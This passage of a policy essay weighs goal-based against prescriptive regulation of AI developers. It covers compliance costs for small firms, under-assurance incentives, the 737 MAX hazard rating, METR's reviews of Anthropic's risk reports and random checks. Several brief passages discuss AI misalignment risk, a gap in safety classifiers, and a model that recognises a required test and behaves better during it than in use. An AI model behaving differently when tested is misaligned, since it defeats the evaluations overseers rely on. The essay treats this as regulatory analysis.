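British employers have worked under broad, goal-based safety duties since 1974, chiefly the duty to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Decker (2018) studied this system in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a report for the UK government that drew on earlier reviews and conversations with regulators. Most complaints came from smaller businesses, which disliked the uncertainty, and some of them had asked for more prescriptive rules. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, thought the problem might fade as each industry gained experience, but the law was already more than 40 years old when Decker finished the research in 2015.

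Löfstedt cites an earlier report in which small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large ones. Managing the risks of lifting and carrying cost small organisations £341 per employee and large ones £37. If a small firm has ten employees, a large firm has 1,000, and every firm pays the same fixed amount plus the same amount per employee, the fixed amount would be about £3,070, or 90% of the small firm's bill and 8% of the large firm's. This estimate is rough, because employees of small firms may also do more lifting.

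Small firms are also less likely to have their own safety expert, so many hire consultants. By October 2011, more than 2,600 consultants were on a new official register. According to Löfstedt, some recommended measures that the law did not require and that did little or nothing for safety. Many businesses paid for annual tests of kettles and microwaves, although the electrical safety regulations did not specifically require them. Löfstedt blamed most problems of this kind on how people applied the regulations, not on the regulations themselves. That is probably true of the kettle tests, but people are more likely to misapply a duty when it doesn't say how much is enough.

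Solicitors in England and Wales had a similar experience after their regulator replaced many detailed rules with required outcomes in 2011. Decker reports concern that smaller practices were doing more than they needed to comply, because the penalties for failing were serious and they could pass the cost on to clients. Some lawyers treated the optional examples of good behaviour as binding rules. But the regulator also saw some smaller entrants finding new ways to comply, so the flexibility was useful to smaller firms too.

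The British evidence has large gaps. Small firms would probably also pay more per employee under detailed rules, and Decker found little systematic research comparing detailed rules with goal-based ones. Decker also notes an argument that complex rules favour companies that can pay for advice on getting around them. According to *Engagement of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises in occupational safety and health*, there is relatively little evidence on how small firms handle safety, and it is spread thinly across industries. A research review in The Conversation's *Regulations can burden small businesses* found that regulation can burden small firms but that some of it benefits them.

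It is also unclear how common excessive work is. RoSPA thought that doing too little was a much bigger problem, and cited research for HSE that found little evidence of employers overreacting to their duties. In Sweden, inspectors demanded improvements at about 80% of the 1,343 workplaces they visited between 2022 and 2024, according to Karlsson (2026). The companies had 5 to 100 employees, and smaller workshops were especially weak at investigating, assessing and documenting risks. The inspections did not include larger companies, so they can't show that small companies do worse than larger ones, but a small company can find a duty expensive and still do too little to meet it.

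### Estimates of what American AI rules cost

California's privacy rules require companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including some automated decisions. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) describes one of the more detailed official estimates of the cost. After talking to people in industry, economists working for the state estimated that each business would need 120 hours in its first year. At $56.40 an hour, a blend of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, this came to $6,768. The economists expected later assessments to cost 15% to 30% as much per year.

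The economists assumed the same 120 hours for every business, so their estimate treats the whole first-year cost as fixed. Rinehart adds that many small businesses would have to hire outside specialists. At $148 an hour, a typical rate for a cybersecurity consultant, 120 hours would cost $17,760. A company of ten would pay $1,776 per employee for a consultant, while a company of 1,000 that used its own staff would pay about $7. These are privacy rules that specify much of what an assessment must cover, so high fixed costs also arise outside goal-based regulation.

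Officials made a similar calculation for a proposed federal rule that would have required companies with very large AI models or computing clusters to report quarterly to the Commerce Department. They estimated that reporting would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups said this was far too low. The groups had an interest in saying so, but Rinehart also points out that officials often base such estimates on personal judgement and rarely check them afterwards.

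Rinehart asked chatbots to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours that compliance would take. For California's risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used a similar method on the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which still required regular outside audits. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At a company of ten, the first-year work would take 6% to 16% of all staff time. This is weak evidence because the chatbots had no records from companies that had done the work, and Rinehart himself stresses how widely the estimates varied.

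A company of ten would be very unlikely to have to do all of that work under the law New York passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's is meant to apply to small developers, and that New York's also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. This relief comes from legal thresholds rather than goal-based duties, and small developers may still have to confirm that they fall below the thresholds. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, tells companies to start by listing every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimating the computing power used for each.

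### What small and open-weight developers have asked for

ACT | The App Association, a trade group representing small technology companies, objected to a flexible provision in the third draft of the EU code. The draft required model evaluations as rigorous as those in leading scientific journals or major machine learning conferences. A small company that lacked the money or expertise could use another method only if it notified the EU's AI Office and agreed on the method with it. The draft gave no examples of acceptable alternatives.

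This provision let a small company argue for a method that suited it, which is what goal-based regulation is supposed to offer. ACT thought the negotiation would be slow, unpredictable and hard for a company without legal staff. It asked for templates, checklists, worked examples, guidance in tiers and fixed timetables, most of which would have made the code more like a set of rules. (The final code gives small signatories some relief on reporting and lets them ask the AI Office for help.)

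ACT has an interest in lighter regulation. It told S&P Global Market Intelligence that the economic impact of American state laws "remains uncertain", but it saw a high risk of disruption for small businesses. Regulators may also struggle to give small companies what they want. RoSPA complained in 2011 that small firms rejected prescriptive rules, asked for specific rules for their own industries, and then objected to the amount of detail.

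Critics of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, made a similar complaint about vague standards. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned that even small teams might have to hire an auditor to check their work against "an ambiguous safety standard". Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* argued that open-source developers could not meet the bill's demands, and that the bill would soon cover harmless models as computing power grew.

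Lawmakers often expect developers of open software to control things they can't. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 Californian law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to make an age range available to apps. Apple can do this easily, but a version of Linux maintained by volunteers may have no central accounts. After open-source groups objected, lawmakers revised the wording to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

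That exclusion depends on the licence, not on the developer's size or the product's risk, so a giant company could use it while a two-person company selling closed software could not. Large companies also support open models. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the more than 250 organisations that signed a letter supporting open-weight AI in the summer of 2026.

Slater argues that duties should match what each developer knows and controls, and opposes a general exemption for open projects. Applied to AI, this would mean that the developer of an open-weight model must test it thoroughly before release but need not promise to monitor people who run it on their own computers. This is fair to the developer, but it doesn't make the model safer. If the risk would be acceptable only with monitoring, the developer should not release the model openly.

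Slater also notes that open-source groups needed technical and legal expertise to get the Californian law changed. Under a goal-based regime, a small developer might need similar expertise each time it had to persuade a regulator that its method was good enough.

### Ways to reduce the fixed cost

Supporters of goal-based regulation can accept most of this and reply that governments and larger companies could do much of the fixed work once for everyone. The next table shows how much this could help with low-risk models in the earlier example. It assumes that a good template cuts the fixed work from 500 hours to 200, and that a short official code of practice cuts it to 50.

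| Help available | Hours per low-risk model, company of 10 | Hours per low-risk model, company of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 150 |
| Template | 300 | 120 |
| Code of practice | 150 | 105 |

Buhl and colleagues suggest that templates and shared guidance could lower documentation costs. The safety case templates for cyberattacks and misuse show a developer which claims it needs to support, so it doesn't have to invent the argument's structure. But the developer still has to choose tests and decide whether the results are good enough, which takes more expertise than filling in a form. A template written for frontier models could increase the work if a small company thought it had to complete every part.

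A regulator could publish a complete standard argument that it will accept for a common type of model. It might, for example, accept the planning model's argument for any tool that can output only items from a fixed, harmless list. HSE has published example risk assessments and online tools for offices, shops and charity shops, and respondents to Löfstedt's review welcomed the examples. Standard arguments work when many companies do similar things. They would not help the biologists who redesign viruses, and a company might copy one without noticing that its own model is different.

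Many small companies build products on a model that a larger developer has already tested, and they may be able to rely on that developer's safety case. If the larger developer has shown that the model can't help with a cyberattack, a start-up that uses it to summarise legal contracts shouldn't have to repeat the tests. The start-up would only need to show that its own changes don't affect that finding and that it uses the model within the limits of the original case. But further training can add abilities or weaken safeguards, and the larger developer may keep the details of its case confidential. If the original case relied on filters that run on the larger developer's servers, it won't cover a copy that the start-up downloads and runs itself.

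**Help from the regulator.** Britain's food regulator provides packs that help businesses in different parts of the industry set up safety procedures, according to Decker. In Scotland, a publicly funded centre offers small businesses free and confidential workplace visits. An AI regulator could offer something similar, such as a day with a specialist who tells a start-up which tests it can skip. The main difficulty is finding staff, since the same specialists could be examining frontier models. Löfstedt considered sending travelling safety advisers to small firms but rejected the idea, partly because of the cost and the risk of encouraging excessive caution.

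Regulators can offer rules as an optional safe route to compliance. HSE's Approved Codes of Practice (53 in 2011) explain how to meet particular legal duties. An employer may use another method, but if HSE prosecutes it and shows that it didn't follow the relevant part of a code, a court can find it at fault unless it proves that it complied in some other way. A small firm can therefore follow the code instead of devising its own argument, while a firm with an unusual product can still use a different method.

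This seems the most promising of the five for small developers of low-risk models, because it also tells them when they have done enough. But some who gave evidence to Löfstedt thought the codes were too long and technical for many businesses. Employers' representatives tended to see them as "regulation by the back door", according to RoSPA, while trade unions thought them too weak and imprecise. An optional code can become compulsory in practice if customers or insurers insist on it.

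HSE also writes a code only when, among other conditions, there is a strong case for preferring a particular method. An AI regulator could probably meet that condition for simple, well-understood models with restricted outputs. That would be much harder for a new biology model, so the four biologists would still have to write a full safety case. They might also be unable to pay for the harm if they got it wrong.

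## Whether developers would do too little, and what could prevent it

A developer that could not pay for the harm it caused has less reason to prevent it. The earlier cost formula counted what a disaster would cost everyone, but a company deciding how much assurance to buy is likely to count only what it would lose itself. If it would bear a share s of the loss, it will try to minimise:

c·e + s·p0·exp(−k·e)·L

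Its preferred effort is then (1/k)·ln(1/s) person-months below the best level, or zero if the best level is less than that. The table shows this for the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster with a 1% chance of happening without assurance work.

| Developer's share of the loss | What it would lose | Effort it would choose, in person-months | Chance of disaster remaining | Expected loss to everyone |
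|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | 13.8 | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $1 billion | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1% | $100 million | 4.6 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | 0 | 1 in 100 | $100 million |

A developer that bears 1% of the loss does a third of the assurance work that would be best for everyone. By doing less, it saves about $460,000 and raises the expected loss by $9.9 million.

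A company also can't lose more than it has. One worth $100 million would choose 4.6 person-months of effort whether the disaster would cost $100 million, $10 billion or $1 trillion, because its effort stops rising once the potential damage exceeds its assets. Premise 4, that developers will do as much work as the risk level calls for, is therefore least plausible for small companies with very dangerous models.

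The legal economist Steven Shavell studied this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If people must pay for any harm they cause, those whose assets are worth less than the harm take too little care, take up dangerous activities too readily, and have less reason to buy insurance. The problem is milder if they must pay only when they were careless, because they can then avoid liability by being careful enough.

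In the $10 billion example, taking enough care would mean 13.8 person-months of work, costing about $690,000. A company with $3.7 billion to lose would otherwise do 11.8 person-months for $590,000 and face an expected liability of $100,000, so both options would cost it about the same. Any company with more to lose would do the full 13.8 person-months. But a court can apply this rule only if it knows how much care is enough, and AI has no settled good practice for the court to consult.

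Delay can also discourage assurance. Suppose each person-month of assurance delays a release by two days, and each day of delay costs the developer $1 million in sales. Each person-month then costs the developer about $2 million, and it would stop at 6.4 person-months even if it bore the whole loss from a disaster. That would still be too little if its customers bought from a rival during the delay, because most of the developer's lost sales would not be a loss to society.

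Some companies test too much for minor harms. A chatbot that insults a celebrity does little harm but could cost its developer a lot of business, so the developer may test for insults more than the harm justifies.

### Three ways of doing too little

Even in good faith, a developer may put its model in too low a risk level and then do everything that level requires. In the cost formula, underestimating the chance of disaster by a factor of 100 has the same effect as bearing only 1% of the loss, so a well-meaning developer that made this mistake would also stop at 4.6 person-months.

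A developer may instead accept the right level but stop working as soon as its safety case would pass review. Suppose a reviewer can't tell a case based on eight person-months of work from one based on 13.8. A developer that bears 1% of the loss would stop at eight, leaving about a 1 in 5,500 chance of disaster instead of 1 in 100,000.

The regulator can also neglect whatever carries a low-risk label. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin's *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012) points out that regulators who sort by risk tend to concentrate on the high risks, although low-risk companies and activities usually make up most of what they regulate. Suppose 20 high-risk models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and 2,000 low-risk models each have a 1 in 50,000 chance. The low-risk models would cause twice as many disasters in total. Neglect also makes it safer for developers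 to understate risk, since nobody will check.

### How a hazard rating limited the analysis of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

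Aircraft certification in the US already matches the depth of analysis to the severity of a failure. A "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure is limited to one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, these limits allow about ten major failures a year and one catastrophic failure in 1,000 years.

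Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". In its 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee explained that a more severe rating would have required Boeing to do two detailed analyses of how faults in individual parts could lead to the failure. The committee also thought that a more severe rating should have stopped Boeing from relying on one sensor.

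Boeing had tested the rating with pilots in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests reproduced the movement of the aircraft's tail but not the sensor fault that would cause it. The simulator pilots therefore did not face the false warnings about speed and altitude that distracted the crews who crashed.

Boeing also made the software more powerful during development. It first allowed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing did not record its revised analysis in the relevant safety assessment, so specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, may not have known about the change.

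*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, examined Boeing's motives. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model. Employees noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

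Honest error and self-interest are hard to separate here, since Boeing's engineers may have believed the rating while the company had good reasons not to question it. Boeing made the mistake even though it had always stood to lose a great deal from a fatal design, far more than the $2.5 billion-plus it agreed to pay in 2021 to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Making a company bear a large share of the loss does little to prevent such mistakes if the company thinks the loss won't happen.

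In the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, effort needed to go to the right hazard. For the 737 MAX, the most useful analysis was not compulsory because the rating was too low to require it.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has provided the best public evidence on how an AI company judges its own risk level, by publishing long risk reports and letting METR review parts of them. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings.

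Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

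A regulator might have accepted the report if it asked only whether the risk was low, but sent it back if it asked whether Anthropic had shown the risk to be low for the right reasons. The difference will matter more as models improve, because METR was persuaded mainly by what amounts to an inability argument. Anthropic acknowledges that this argument could fail if its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, or if capabilities change suddenly with scale.

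METR has also reviewed the sections on AI automating research and development in two of Anthropic's risk reports. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the February 2026 report's conclusion that the risk was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). After reviewing the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

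If they had, Anthropic had put its models at too low a level, but this would not show bad faith. METR noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous use. Because Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, its previous estimate of the remaining risk relied on a safeguard that was weaker than the company thought.

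None of this shows that Anthropic does less than its competitors. METR could find these weaknesses because Anthropic had written down its reasoning and shared an internal version. A company that published little and invited no outside review would have given outsiders much less to criticise.

### A delay that no law required

AI companies sometimes do more than they have to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend).

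Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Someone who believed developers always do the least they can would not have predicted this.

The delay probably did much less to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic continued its other research during the six weeks.

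These estimates measure different things. The delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. It could also be worthwhile without changing that date, if Anthropic used the time to make the next model safer, but neither estimate measures that benefit. Because better security is a safety measure rather than assurance, the delay is only indirect evidence of how much assurance Anthropic would do.

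Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that other companies soon become more interested in those practices. In the cost formula, this works like making a company bear a larger share of the loss, since a careless company would lose staff as well as money. But this incentive applies only to practices that applicants can see, and few applicants could judge whether a company had tested its filters for long enough.

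Earlier in the autumn, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. He does not think voluntary effort is sufficient and now wants legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. He notes, for example, that Amodei's worries did not lead Anthropic to delay its public share sale. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

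### A minimum, a high default and an early review

Lawmakers could require a minimum amount of assurance from every developer. This helps most with developers that would otherwise do little or nothing. In the $10 billion example, a minimum of 4.6 person-months would cost about $230,000 for the company that has $10 million to lose, and would reduce the expected loss to everyone from $100 million to $10 million.

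The same minimum would cost the company that identifies birds $230,000 for almost no benefit, so a universal minimum has to be small. A 20-hour screening test costs about $6,700 at the same rates, or roughly $13 million for 2,000 models. It would catch some models with the wrong label but do little about developers that stop assurance work too early on dangerous models. Some of those developers might treat meeting the minimum as proof that they had done enough.

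Requiring developers to treat their models as high-risk until they show otherwise would deal better with understatement. Suppose, as before, that a low-risk model needs 100 hours of work and a high-risk one needs 3,000. Suppose also that a 40-hour test would reveal which kind a model is, and that the developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of being high-risk.

If the default is low, running the test takes the developer 40 hours, with a 10% chance of another 2,900, for an average of 330 hours, so the developer saves time by skipping it. If the default is high, the same 40 hours give a 90% chance of avoiding 2,900 hours of work, so the developer wants to run the test.

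This matters because strict regimes can discourage testing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that companies will avoid tests that might show a model behaving badly if the results could block its release. A high default only reduces this problem, because a developer can still choose an easy test. The high default also creates some work for developers of harmless models, even if the bird company has to write only its one page.

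An independent review of the risk level before the developer starts on the full safety case would also help to stop developers from understating it. If someone outside Boeing had examined the "major" rating and asked what else pilots would see when the sensor failed, Boeing might have had to do the missing analysis. An early review also takes less work than a late one, because the reviewer can read a few pages on the worst credible accident instead of hundreds on how the developer prevents it.

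The main drawbacks are delay, the reviewers' time and the risk that the reviewer depends on the company. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not do so, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up competitors' work. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's word for much of the argument.

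Amodei proposes legally requiring leading companies to accept resident evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports this. Both also think the government should be able to block a model whose risk is unacceptable. Lifland expects such decisions to involve contested judgements but still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Westover is more pessimistic about reviewing safety cases. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He thinks reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let companies continue, and would end up approving dangerous models. This is a serious objection to relying on the full case, but it applies less to an early review of the risk level, because a reviewer can often see that a catastrophe is plausible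 without knowing how to rule it out. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that the risk level can be hard to judge too, and a cautious regulator would choose the higher level when reviewers can't agree.

### Reassessment and random checks

A risk level that was right at first can become wrong later, for example if a developer gives a model new tools or offers it to many more people. Lawmakers could list changes like these as triggers that require the developer to review the level. For MCAS, the obvious trigger would have been the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Amodei suggests requiring a new risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

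If the list of triggers is too long, developers will spend time reassessing trivial changes, and if it is too short, risk will rise gradually between reviews. Triggers also depend on someone noticing the change. A list of new tools and new users would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, but a review on a fixed date might have. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing each model at release.

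Random checks keep the regulator from neglecting low-risk models and make it riskier for developers to understate a model's risk. In the example above, calling a high-risk model low-risk saves the developer 2,900 hours, worth about $970,000. If the regulator checks 5% of the models labeled low-risk and always discovers a false label, the penalty has to be over $19 million before labeling the model honestly is cheaper. If checks find only half of the false labels, the penalty has to be nearly $39 million.

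A company with $10 million can't pay either. The regulator would have to check about 10% of such companies' models if its checks were perfectly accurate, or about 20% if they missed half of the false labels. Small companies are therefore harder to deter with occasional checks and large fines, and would face more frequent inspections, so goal-based regulation may be less easy on them than some hoped.

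Checking 5% of 2,000 models for 200 hours each would take 20,000 hours a year, about the working time of 11 people. Finding people qualified to do the checks may be harder than finding the hours. Schuett and colleagues recommend urgently building up regulators' expertise, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

### Penalties, liability and insurance

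Outside reviewers can discover a false label but lack the power to enforce a correction. Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish its doubts, which may embarrass a company, but it can't fine the company or withdraw a product.

If a regulator fines every developer that rates its model's risk too low, cautious companies will choose ratings that are too high and waste effort. Others may stop writing down their doubts, which would make their safety cases less informative. A better rule would punish developers for hiding evidence or failing to run an obvious test, rather than for making a careful estimate that turned out to be wrong. Under that rule, Boeing would have had more to fear from withholding the 2012 simulator result than from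 the rating alone. However, proving what a company knew is slow and expensive.

Liability for harm gives a developer a reason to keep improving safety after its safety case would pass, because a disaster would still cost it money. Liability doesn't require an inspector to judge the evidence in advance, and its main costs are those of the legal system. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works best when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or could easily escape a lawsuit. His argument supports using both for AI, because developers often know more than regulators, but many couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and victims of a pandemic might never learn that a model had helped start it.

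Compulsory insurance could cover some of what a small company can't pay. Suppose the company with $10 million has to insure for $1 billion against the $10 billion disaster. If it does no assurance work, an insurer would expect to pay out $10 million and have to charge at least that much. If it does 9.2 person-months of work for $460,000, the expected payout falls to $100,000. This gives the company a strong reason to do the work, although the uninsured $9 billion still keeps its effort below the best level.

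This depends on the insurer being able to tell how much the work has reduced the risk. If it can't, it will charge every company a similar premium, and each will have less reason to be careful than before. Insurers have no past claims for AI-enabled catastrophes to guide their prices, so some might refuse to cover the worst cases or charge so much that harmless start-ups could not afford a policy. For more common harms, such as dosing errors in hospitals, an insurer with its own money at stake could still be a useful second judge of the risk level.

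### Whether prescriptive rules would do better

A prescriptive rule can require 13.8 person-months of work from a company that would have chosen to do none, and an inspector can check fairly easily whether the company did it. Under a goal-based regime, the company can argue that less is enough, and the regulator has to explain why it isn't. Prescriptive rules therefore have an advantage where developers bear little of the loss and the regulator knows roughly how much work is right.

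But companies can also do the minimum needed to pass under rules, and can aim for it more precisely because they know the pass mark. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. A developer could similarly train a model on questions like those in a required virology test. Even if the developer were honest, a model that recognised the test might behave better during it than in use.

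Prescriptive rules that impose different duties at different risk levels do not prevent developers from understating risk either, because a developer would still gain by claiming a lower level. Compute thresholds are harder to dispute, but a company can train its model with slightly less compute than the threshold.

Rules that apply regardless of risk level avoid this problem. Westover prefers temporary limits of this kind, such as barring AI companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous each model was, but the limit would hold back harmless research along with dangerous research.

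Amodei suggests a shorter waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. According to Lifland, this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. It would be easy to check whether a company had complied, but the company could comply by waiting 60 days without learning anything more about its model.
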